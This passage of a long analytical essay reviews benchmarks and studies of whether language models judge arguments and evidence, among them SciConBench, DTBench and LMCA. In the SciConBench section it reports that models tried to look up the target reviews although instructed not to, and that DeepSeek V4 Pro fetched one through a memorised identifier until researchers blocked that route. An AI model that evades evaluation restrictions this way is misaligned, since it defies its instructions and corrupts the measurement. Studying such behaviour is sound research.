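A forecast can come with reasons that read like an evaluation. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blogger asked a system from FutureSearch how likely it was that colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040. The system read websites for five minutes and answered 7 per cent. It gave as reasons that over 200 viruses cause colds, that the project he had in mind left little time for trials, and that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. These are separate obstacles, so a low number makes sense. If there were a 40 per cent chance of overcoming each one independently, the chance of overcoming all three would be 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. But nobody can score this forecast for years,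 and the system might have listed the same obstacles to justify a number it reached in some other way.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* attributes the bots' success largely to how much research they do. In half an hour, a system can do research and analysis that would take the author a week, and one read Amharic election results from the Ethiopian election board's files. A bot could therefore match professionals by finding more evidence, even if it weighed each piece somewhat worse. Conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, test that weighing more directly, because the forecaster has to work out what a supposition would change. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on these when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts the author consulted thought models were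 still behind top superforecasters on them.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments also provide answers that nobody had in advance. An early test was BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published in 2024. It paired the real abstract of a neuroscience paper with a copy whose result had been changed, and a model's choice was the version to which it assigned the higher probability. The models chose correctly about 81 per cent of the time and neuroscientists about 63 per cent. But the altered abstracts may have read slightly oddly, and a model could have used that surface cue to choose.

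*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two AI research ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks. The test used 1,585 pairs from published papers, and at least one idea in each pair was newer than the June 2024 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Without special training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models were right about half the time, even when they could search earlier papers. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs labelled with the winner, and it reached 77 per cent with the search tool. The trained model also got 63.6 per cent on ideas from a project whose results nobody had published, so it could not have looked up the results.

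This study shows that a model can learn to predict which ideas work from the results of experiments instead of human ratings. It doesn't show that the model reasons its way to the answer, because training on 6,000 examples would teach it to adapt the results of similar ideas. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on chains of thought that had led to correct answers, accuracy stayed at about 48 per cent, though they suspect that the reasoning in those examples was poor.

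In tests for surface cues, the model did slightly better when the winning idea was longer, but adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. On 45 pairs, the system got 64.4 per cent right (29 pairs), and a majority vote among five specialists got 48.9 per cent (22 pairs). With so few pairs, the system's real advantage over experts could easily be much smaller than the measured one.

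The natural sciences seem harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 questions drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Models read a description of the set-up and the measurements, then predicted the outcome as a multiple choice, a number or a short explanation. Accuracy ranged from 14 to 26 per cent across 15 models and was about 20 per cent for human experts.

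The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could answer. Sehwag and colleagues asked both groups to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80 per cent on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent whatever rating they gave. This supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that a model's expressions of doubt don't reflect any internal measure of confidence, at least for this kind of question. The claim can't be true of forecasting systems in general, because a bot whose probabilities were unrelated to how often it was right would lose badly to professionals. But bots often combine several models and runs, so some of their calibration may come from the combination.

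*TasteVal* (2026) suggests that progress on such predictions is slow. Models had to predict how well machine-learning experiments proposed by people or other models would score. Their error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Rerunning 24 of the experiments nine times each showed that chance variation alone accounts for an error of at least 0.211, so even a perfect judge couldn't reach zero.

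### Drawing conclusions from medical trials

A prediction can be right for reasons that have little to do with weighing evidence. Cochrane reviews are closer to what people usually mean by evaluating evidence. Reviewers collect the studies on a medical question, assess how trustworthy each one is, and state what the studies together support. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark of 9,214 questions (as of October 2026) built from these reviews. A model receives a review's question, searches the web and writes a one-paragraph conclusion, which the researchers compare with the review's. The reference answers are expert judgements, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts on new questions, not with ground truth.

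The main test used 268 reviews published after the main models' training cutoffs. A model with a search engine can look up a published review, so the researchers built a "clean room" that removes search results from Cochrane's site, results whose titles contain "Cochrane" or the review's title, and anything published after the review. Models tried to find the reviews even when the instructions forbade it. DeepSeek V4 Pro used an identifier it had memorised to fetch a review from another database, until the researchers blocked that route. In a sample of 150 outputs from the search tools, the filters had removed every copy of the target reviews but missed a few indirect leaks, such as news coverage.

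An LLM judge scores the model's conclusion by splitting it and the review's conclusion into single facts and checking them against each other. Precision is the share of the model's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share it contradicts. If a model states 50 facts, and the review supports 25 and contradicts 5, precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Recall is the share of the review's facts that the model's conclusion covers. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), so with a recall of 0.30, the model in this example would have an F1 of 0.36. The LLM judge agreed with two doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other.

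| System | F1 from memory | F1 with open web | F1 in the clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Every system did worse in the clean room than on the open web, so a good part of the open-web scores came from looking up the answer. Reading the studies in the clean room hardly improved on answering from memory, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse. This second result is a bigger problem for the view that models evaluate evidence. One possible reason for it is that many Cochrane reviews update earlier editions whose conclusions usually still hold, so a model may remember the old conclusion and adapt it. That would again be the weaker form of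 repetition.

Jung and colleagues read 20 records of models at work. In 18, the model made a mistake in drawing its conclusion, such as overstating very uncertain evidence or inventing the size of an effect. In only 6 did the model fail to find or choose the right sources. This suggests that models weigh medical evidence badly even when they have it.

The low scores probably exaggerate the problem, because a true statement counts against the model if the review doesn't mention it. In the clean room, the review contradicted only 6.3 per cent of the facts that o3-deep-research gave, and neither supported nor contradicted another 48.7 per cent. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95 when submitted as the answer. Nobody has measured how a second team of experts would score, and that team might well emphasise different findings. Newer models have also improved somewhat. The benchmark's website,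 Princeton University's *SciConBench*, adds new reviews every month. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 on 185 recent ones, and six other new models scored between 0.299 and 0.324.

### Questions where the familiar answer is wrong

Researchers can also write questions for which similar items suggest the wrong answer. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) did this by changing the rules of familiar tasks. One task was addition in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten, so 45 + 36 is 82, not the familiar 81. GPT-4 did much worse on most of the altered tasks than on the originals, though usually better than chance. Models of that time seem to have had some general procedure but also to have relied heavily on familiar cases.

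*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test, DTBench, which is one of the index's three benchmarks. It has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. They concern agents who face accurate predictions of their own behaviour or interact with copies of themselves. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of the questions from scratch, and Cooper checked every answer independently. According to Epoch AI, random guessing scores 40 per cent. Claude Fable 5 scored 98 per cent, getting about eight questions wrong.

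Many questions of this kind are based on Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, but they agree on what each one recommends in a given case.

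Here is an invented example. The closed box now contains either $1,500 or nothing, the open box still contains $1,000, and the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, whatever you choose. What does evidential decision theory recommend? The expected winnings are

closed box only: 0.8 × $1,500 = $1,200;
both boxes: 0.2 × $1,500 + $1,000 = $1,300.

The theory recommends both boxes. In general, if the closed box may contain M, the open box contains T and the predictor is right with probability p, it recommends the closed box alone only when pM > (1 − p)M + T, which means

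p > 1/2 + T/(2M).

In the original problem, the predictor has to be right just over 50 per cent of the time for evidential decision theory to recommend taking only the closed box. With the new amounts, the threshold is about 83 per cent. A model that relied on similar texts instead of calculating with the new amounts would wrongly answer "closed box only", because discussions of evidential decision theory nearly always pair the theory with that choice.

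If many of the 407 questions resemble this one, a model could not get anywhere near 98 per cent by retrieving or adapting old verdicts. However, original questions may still follow patterns that a model has seen solved. Oesterheld and colleagues had also used their own questions in a December 2024 paper, so if any of those are in DTBench, later models might have seen them. I would be surprised if either of these accounted for most of the score, but they could account for some of it.

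The result also covers only part of judging an argument. In a decision problem, the premises are given and the model has to work out what follows. Alice and Bob also have to decide whether the premises are believable, how central an objection is, and how much a counterintuitive consequence should count. Models' opinions on decision theory show how hard it is to learn anything from verdicts on open questions like these. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that more capable models in the 2024 paper were more likely to favour taking only the closed box, and that every model in an informal test in June 2025 did so. Better reasoning could have produced this agreement, but so could similar training text. DTBench keeps 130 questions about such attitudes separate from the 407 and doesn't score them.

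### Tracing answers to the training text

Researchers can also estimate which training documents shaped a model's answer. Laura Ruis and colleagues did this in 2024 with two models of 7 and 35 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used influence functions, which estimate how much more or less probable an answer would become if a given document carried more weight in training. Among the 5 million documents they examined, the most influential ones often contained the answer when the question was factual, but rarely when it was a simple mathematical problem. For the mathematical problems, the influential documents tended to show how to solve that type of problem, through formulas or code, and the same documents influenced the answers to different problems of the same type.

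This is evidence that a model can learn a method from human text without copying results. But the 5 million documents were a small sample of the training text, so the answers may have been in documents that the researchers didn't examine. There are also fixed methods for solving simple mathematics problems, but not for evaluating most arguments. A similar study of verdicts on arguments could help show whether a model is adapting old assessments. If the documents that influenced a verdict on Bob's objection mostly discussed utilitarianism and infinity, it might be. If they covered many subjects and shared only that someone pointed out that a claim fell outside a theory's scope, adaptation would look less likely.

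Developers could also guarantee novelty by training a model only on text written before a certain date. Continental drift would make a good test case. Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, and most geologists rejected it until surveys of the sea floor persuaded them in the 1960s. A model trained on nothing later than 1930 that averaged its sources would reject the theory too. The experimenters could then give it the sea-floor measurements without anyone's conclusions from them. If the model came to favour Wegener's theory more, but didn't when they scrambled the measurements, it would be hard to say that it had adapted an existing opinion.

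The experiment would be difficult to run well. Much less text survives from before 1930 than people have written since, so the model would be weaker than current ones and might fail for that reason alone. A modern preface to an old book could reveal the answer. The developers would also have to teach the model to answer questions without using examples from a modern assistant, because those would reintroduce modern judgements.

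### New mathematics

Language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. *Tetlock Among the Machines* gives this as the reason its author no longer thinks that models are poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. If someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check each step against fixed rules of logic. A new proof that passes meets two of the readings of "without human judgements", since nobody had judged it before and nobody's rating decides whether it is correct. People only have to check that the formal statement matches the claim they meant to prove.

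A checked proof refutes the claim that models can only reproduce reasoning that people have already written down. It is weaker evidence that they can evaluate reasoning, because the checker may have done the evaluating. Suppose each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability q. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a probability q = 0.001 of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is over 99 per cent, even if the model can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. This gives sceptics only limited support, however, because on a hard theorem, a system that strung together plausible steps with no sense of which were promising would have a q so small that no realistic number of attempts would help.

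A proof checker can't do this for informal arguments, because it takes the axioms as given and either accepts or rejects each step. Bob's trolley objection depends on whether people's reactions to the cases are good evidence about morality, and on how much those reactions should count against a theory with other advantages. What a model learns from proofs may help it notice when a conclusion doesn't follow or an objection ignores a stated assumption. It is an empirical question whether this also helps the model weigh considerations that fall short of proof, and mathematical results can't settle it, however impressive.

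## How closely do models agree with experts about arguments?

For informal objections like Bob's, researchers compare models' verdicts with people's ratings. The most detailed comparison uses LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), Redwood Research's collection of rated objections (called critiques). The version that Cooper and colleagues described in September 2025 contains 951 critiques of 442 positions. That is about two thirds as many critiques as in the enlarged version of August 2026. The two versions use different scoring methods, so their scores aren't comparable.

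### What the experts rated

The experts rate critiques rather than positions because critiques are easier to agree about, as the example of Alice and Bob showed. Cooper and colleagues think rating is easier still when the text supplies context, such as the replies its author has already considered. They also think some qualities are easier to rate separately than as part of one overall mark. They assume rating arguments helps people reach better conclusions. If that were wrong, the ratings would be less useful, but researchers could still use them to test whether a model judges arguments as experts do.

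The positions range from one line to many-page essays, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, a notice offering an early release to safety researchers. In the 2025 version, 168 positions came from books and 108 from magazines, blogs or online forums. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the team generated many, had its best LLM judges rate them, and chose from those the judges disagreed on and those they rated highly, whether correctly or not. The dataset therefore contains many critiques that are unusually hard for a model to rate.

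Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1, which takes about 5 to 15 minutes when both texts are short.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position depends on the claims under attack |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can work out what it means |
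| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to an argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one problem |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Argument strength in the broader sense used so far corresponds to the product of the centrality and strength scores. Someone who fully believed a position should, after reading a critique with centrality c and strength s, believe the position to degree 1 − cs. To illustrate centrality, suppose a position gives X a 50 per cent chance and Y an independent 50 per cent chance, and concludes that Z, which follows from either, has a 75 per cent chance. Refuting X would lower the chance of Z to 50 per cent, a loss of one third, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of about 1/3. Bob's infinity objection would have a centrality near 0 once Alice limits her theory to finite cases, however strong it is against the unlimited theory.

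Under the rubric, appeals to authority earn nothing for strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores 0 against a defence of dualism, the view that the mind isn't physical. A general complaint that the position doesn't justify its claims usually scores 0 too. Adding a bad example to a sound refutation lowers its correctness score but not its strength score. A model that rated critiques by how popular their conclusions were, or by how rigorous they sounded, would often disagree with raters who followed these rules.

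### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that premises which only describe how things are cannot establish what anyone ought to do. One position in the dataset claims to have found a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Under this position, both premises are descriptive, since the first reports a belief and the second is about whether a person's beliefs are true.

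One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated this critique 0 overall, and Chi Nguyen rated it 0.05. The word does occur in premise 1, but only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia thinks. Someone who denies that anyone ever ought to do anything could still accept the premise, just as someone who knows snow is white could accept that Aunt Dahlia believes it is green.

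A better critique is that the problem lies in premise 2, which is partly a claim about what people ought to do. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same three raters scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 overall, with 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. It wrote that premise 1 is "grammatically descriptive", which is almost the reason the critique fails. But it then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy.

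Sceptics would expect this kind of mistake. The standard complaint about arguments like this one is that they hide an "ought", and the bad critique makes that complaint in the standard words. The good critique makes the same complaint about a different premise, so a judge that relied on familiar associations would struggle to tell them apart. But a hurried student could also make this mistake, and it was one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset. Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical of how models fail, in that the model reached its verdict without much thinking. When they put rated examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these failures.

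### How much the experts disagreed

Models' agreement with the experts would mean little if the experts disagreed with each other about critiques as much as philosophers disagree about utilitarianism. To check, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them, all without seeing each other's ratings. They then discussed their differences in two meetings that took seven or eight hours in total. They were told to change a rating only because of a specific consideration, not just because others disagreed.

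Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between ratings as a weighted average of their differences, with the overall score counting for half. The raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. The ratings of GPT-5, the best model at the time, were 0.169 from the final average. This comparison favours the experts, because their own ratings went into that average. A fairer comparison uses the 209 critiques that Oesterheld and Cooper had both rated. Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 from Cooper's first ratings, and GPT-5's were 0.208 from them.

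Most large disagreements arose because raters had read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a refutation, and discussion usually resolved them. People with opposite views about one critique's conclusion came to agree closely about its strength, as proponents of rating arguments would expect.

Three large disagreements remained. One was about a critique of the view that only interference by others makes people less free, so lacking money does not. The critique is that this view counterintuitively implies that a person whose legs the government removed at birth is unfree to walk, but a person born without legs is not. Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, while three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. How strong it seems depends on how the rater reacts to the example, so even careful raters can disagree.

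The dataset also relies heavily on one person, Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version. The 2025 ranking of models uses only her ratings, so a model's score mainly measures how closely it agrees with her. The other raters' results suggest that her judgements aren't eccentric. But those raters worked on the same project and discussed their disagreements with her, so they may share assumptions that philosophers from another tradition would reject. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

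### The results in 2025

The main score for models was the weighted pairwise ranking error. It compares two critiques of the same position at a time. If the expert's overall ratings are rᵢ and rⱼ, with rᵢ > rⱼ, the model's error on the pair is

0 if it also rates i higher;
(rᵢ − rⱼ)/2 if it rates them equally;
rᵢ − rⱼ if it rates j higher.

The researchers average the errors over all pairs of critiques for a position, then over positions. Suppose an expert gives the good critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 1, the bad one 0, and an invented third critique 0.3, while a model gives them 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. The model correctly ranks the good critique first, so the two pairs that include it have no error. It wrongly ranks the bad critique above the third one, which gives an error of 0.3. The error for this position is therefore (0 + 0 + 0.3)/3 = 0.1. The model's 0.9 is far too high for the bad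 critique, but the size of that mistake doesn't affect the error because only the order matters.

Random ratings had an error of 0.173, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, was only somewhat better at 0.146. Claude Opus 4 had an error of 0.099 and GPT-5 had an error of 0.080, but the uncertainty was about 0.016, so GPT-5 may not have been better than the next few models. Random ratings make half the largest possible error on average, so the largest possible error was about 0.35. When each comparison is weighted by the gap between the expert's ratings, GPT-4o therefore got roughly 42 per cent of the comparisons wrong and GPT-5 about 23 per cent.

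Some of this success may have come from surface cues. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique from the raters but say it was often obvious when a model had written one. The raters could therefore have marked some critiques down for their style, and a model that did the same would have agreed with them more.

"Thinking", the extended reasoning that developers train models to do before they answer, made little difference. In ten comparisons of a model that used thinking with the same or a similar model that didn't, the error was lower with thinking in six, higher in three and the same in one, and the differences were mostly small. The prompt told every model to reason step by step, so the comparisons tested the special training, not chain of thought in general. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefits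 don't carry over to philosophy. If so, this counts against the hope that checking proofs teaches a model to judge informal arguments, at least for models of that generation.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined the enlarged LMCA with two other tests to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other two are DTBench, the decision theory questions discussed above, and ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's opinions are logically consistent. LMCA counts for 60 per cent of the index and the others for 20 per cent each.

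As Epoch AI explains, the LMCA score is now the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The correlation is 1 if the model's ratings rise in exact proportion to the experts' and 0 if there is no linear relationship. It doesn't penalise a model for being too generous to every critique by the same amount. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even the best possible judge would score only about 85. With full marks on the other tests, the ceiling for the index is

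0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

On 10 August 2026, before Claude Opus 5.5 came out, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely predict that LMCA will begin to saturate in about a year. 40 per cent of the index comes from tests of things other than agreement with experts. Even with full marks on those tests, Opus 5 would need an LMCA score of at least 56 to reach 73.6.

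Two of the index's six authors, Joe Benton and Ethan Perez, work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other four work at Redwood Research. Perez also co-wrote the 2025 paper. These ties don't show that the index favours Claude, and in 2025 an OpenAI model came first. But a company could raise its model's score by training on the ratings, so it matters who has access to them. Redwood shares the dataset only on request, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

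### What a few hundred expert ratings can teach

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports how far such training can raise agreement. The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning first. They then averaged the possible digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. For example, if the model gave 7 a probability of 60 per cent and 8 a probability of 40 per cent, the rating would be 7.4.

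Before training, Qwen's ranking error was only slightly higher when it answered immediately (0.108) than when it wrote a chain of thought (0.100). In the same small test, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 without a chain of thought and 0.050 with one. Most of these models' agreement with the experts therefore doesn't depend on written reasoning. The models could be recognising familiar types of critique, or they could be doing some of the evaluation before they write the first word.

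The researchers then trained Qwen to give most probability to digits near the expert's rating. They rewarded nearby digits, not just the exact one, because experts' ratings are uncertain and because a model trained only to get the average right could predict a middling rating by splitting its probability between the two extremes. They repeated the training five times, each time setting aside different critiques for testing. Agreement with experts on the unseen critiques improved every time, closing about half of the gap between Qwen before this training and Opus 4.8.

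Most of the gain came from critiques that the experts considered very weak. In one test set, the untrained model gave an average rating of 0.72 to model-written critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower. It rated 29 per cent of these at 0.9 or above, compared with 10 per cent of equally weak critiques written by people. The trained model rated no critiques in either group that high.

| Critiques that experts rated 0.1 or lower | Number | Untrained model's average | Rated 0.9 or above, untrained | Rated 0.9 or above, trained |
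|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Fluent, confident prose can be at most part of the reason the untrained model overrated the model-written critiques, because the model also rated the weak human-written ones far too highly. LLM judges had also helped to choose the model-written critiques, partly from among those they rated highly, so these critiques were more likely to be ones that a model would overrate.

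Training might only have taught Qwen to distrust the style of other models. To test this, the researchers had it rate reworded versions of the critiques. The ratings hardly changed, and the trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one. The untrained model's ratings were almost as stable, so stability alone isn't a sign of good judgement.

Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, with the trained model doing worse than the untrained one in two of the five tests. The researchers suspected that they had stopped training too early, so in a follow-up on one of the five divisions of the data, they trained the model for twelve passes through the training critiques instead of three.

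| Ranking error on one test set | Untrained | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer training used only 262 critiques and English ratings, but it nearly halved the error in Mandarin. A few hundred single-digit ratings are probably not enough to teach a model what makes a philosophical objection work. More likely, as the researchers also think, Qwen already had most of the ability and training brought it out. But that ability could still be one of predicting how experts would rate a critique.

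### Crowd workers and debate judges

Agreement looks much worse in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, where 12 openly available models compared 13,952 pairs of arguments on 20 debate topics, choosing the better argument or a tie. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, agreed with a human rater 52.9 per cent of the time. Always answering "A" would have matched the human rater about 46 to 48 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of quality being judged.

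The study also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for this model and calls it moderate. Kappa is supposed to remove agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from how often each rater gives each answer. A judge that always answers "A" has pₒ = pₑ, so its kappa should be 0. The study gives it more than 0.41. Its kappa must therefore follow some other calculation, and 0.493 overstates the agreement by the usual standard.

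These results are more informative about the data than about current models. The human raters were crowd workers, not experts, and only one judged each pair, so we don't know how often two workers would have agreed. The models were also old by 2026 standards. The rankings from the two best models correlated at about 0.8 with each other but below 0.5 with the human rankings. Either the models shared a standard that the noisy human judgements obscured, or they relied on the same misleading cues.

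Models come out better when more people rate each item. In *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), 23 models rated 631 debate speeches averaging about 600 words. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. When substituted for one of two human raters, some models agreed with the other at least as well as the person they replaced had. OpenAI's o3 did fairly poorly, although it was among the better models on LMCA in 2025. Agreeing with people about speeches, where delivery and organisation count, may be a different skill from agreeing with experts about objections.

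Even the models that ranked speeches much as people did gave speeches from older computer systems far lower scores than the human raters did. Qwen-72B gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5 on average, nearly two points less than people did. The models' scores may have been more accurate here, since GPT-2, a model from 2019, often wrote incoherently and the human raters may have been lenient.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. Five models, including some from other developers, all rated these speeches higher than those by expert human debaters. No people rated the new speeches, so we can't tell whether they were better or whether the models favoured prose like their own. The result for Qwen's weak critiques makes the second explanation plausible.

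### Judgement during long tasks

A rater sees a finished argument, but much of practical judgement is deciding what to do next. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities and risks, assessed AI agents in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Agents are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Cooper and colleagues cite a section of the full report whose title says that agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts".

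According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks where progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or predicting what an adversary would do. This fits the view that models improve fastest where developers can check their answers automatically. These results are weak evidence of how well models rate arguments, because an agent could recognise a bad plan when shown one and still fail to notice that it is following one.

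### Agreement and imitation

A future model that reaches the ceiling on LMCA might be evaluating the critiques, or it might be predicting how Cooper and her colleagues would rate them. If the experts are good judges, both methods lead to nearly the same ratings, so high agreement does little to show which one the model used.

When experts share a bias, agreement even favours the imitator. Let the experts' average rating of a critique be

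r = q + b + e,

where q is the critique's real quality, b is a bias that they share, and e is chance variation. Suppose that these are independent of one another, with variances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A model that always reports q has a correlation with r of √0.6, or about 0.77. A model that reports q + b has a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89. The perfect evaluator scores lower because it doesn't share the experts' bias. Agreement among the raters can reveal how large e is but not how large b is, so the estimate of 85 for LMCA would be too high for a perfect evaluator if the experts had a bias in common. A score well above 85 would suggest that the model had learned the raters' habits.

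The Qwen model was trained to reproduce expert ratings, so we would expect it to improve even if it were only imitating experts. But it also has to predict ratings for critiques it has never seen. If style, reputation and familiar phrases don't distinguish good critiques from bad ones, the model may have to examine the arguments themselves. Imitating good experts closely enough could then involve much of the same evaluation that they do.

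The results on reworded and translated critiques make it unlikely that Qwen relies on particular words or on features of English prose, which the agreement scores alone don't show. Qwen could still use cues that survive rewording, such as how specific a critique is or how many points it makes. The tendency to overrate weak critiques more often when a model wrote them is hard to explain by the critiques' merits, because the experts considered both groups equally weak.

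Pairs like the two Aunt Dahlia critiques would be even better evidence. Both critiques make the same complaint in similar language, but only one identifies the faulty premise. Researchers could collect many such pairs, write half of the bad critiques in better prose than the good ones, and see which the model prefers. A model that nearly always chose the good critique might still be predicting experts' judgements, but it would have to follow the argument to do so.

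## Do their verdicts follow the evidence or its surface?

Researchers can test whether a model's verdict depends on the argument or its surface by editing the text and asking the model again. The verdict should change with the relevant evidence, but not with the wording, the order or an irrelevant label. Here is an invented pair of texts.

> Text 1: Researchers gave a new drug to a randomly chosen half of 400 people with migraine and a placebo to the rest. After two hours, 60 per cent of the drug group and 40 per cent of the placebo group were free of pain. So the drug relieves migraine.

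> Text 2: Researchers studied 400 people with migraine. They gave a new drug to the half with the mildest pain and a placebo to the rest. After two hours, 60 per cent of the drug group and 40 per cent of the placebo group were free of pain. So the drug relieves migraine.

The texts differ in one phrase, but only the first gives good grounds for its conclusion, because people with mild pain would probably have recovered sooner anyway. A judge that follows the evidence should rate text 1 well above text 2. It should also give text 1 the same rating if the text calls the placebo a dummy pill or reports the placebo group first. A judge has to pass both tests, because one that gives every argument the same mark is never misled by wording, and one that answers at random often changes its verdict when the evidence changes. *PROSE* (2026) describes a way to build such texts from criminal cases by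 deleting either background details or facts that the charge depends on.

A label such as "funded by the manufacturer" isn't irrelevant to a trial, so a verdict may reasonably move a little when it changes.

### Deleting the evidence

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, introduce a test called Fact-Ablated Evaluation. A model reads a claim and a set of sentences, answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information", and cites the sentences it relied on. The researchers then delete those sentences and ask again, four times in all. If a₀ is the model's accuracy at the start and a₁ its accuracy after the first deletion, its immediate sensitivity is

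1 − a₁/a₀.

A model that relied entirely on the deleted sentences would score 1.

On claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o mini had an initial accuracy of 87 per cent and a sensitivity of 0.55. It therefore still gave the original correct verdict on about 39 per cent of claims after the evidence it had cited was deleted. That figure probably overstates the fault, because another sentence in the article may support the same claim. Such support is less likely to remain after four deletions, but GPT-4o mini still gave the original verdict on about 19 per cent of claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so on only about 1 per cent.

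The researchers also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in two ways. Ordinary training on claims with their evidence raised its accuracy from 83 to 96 per cent but lowered its sensitivity from 0.44 to 0.11. When they added copies of the claims without the evidence, with "not enough information" as the correct answer, accuracy was again 96 per cent and sensitivity rose to 0.99. Ordinary training included no cases in which missing evidence changed the correct answer, so it did not teach the model to respond to missing evidence. On one set of climate claims, however, the model was less accurate with the added copies than with ordinary training, at 75 per cent against 84 per cent.

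Other models do better without special training. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withheld the relevant evidence for 300 claims and supplied only items written for other claims. Both judge models declined to decide on the great majority of the claims. The one with 9 billion parameters reached a verdict on 43, and the one with 27 billion on 21. Most of these verdicts matched those the same judge had given when it had the evidence, so the judges may have been relying on memory.

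### Reversing the evidence

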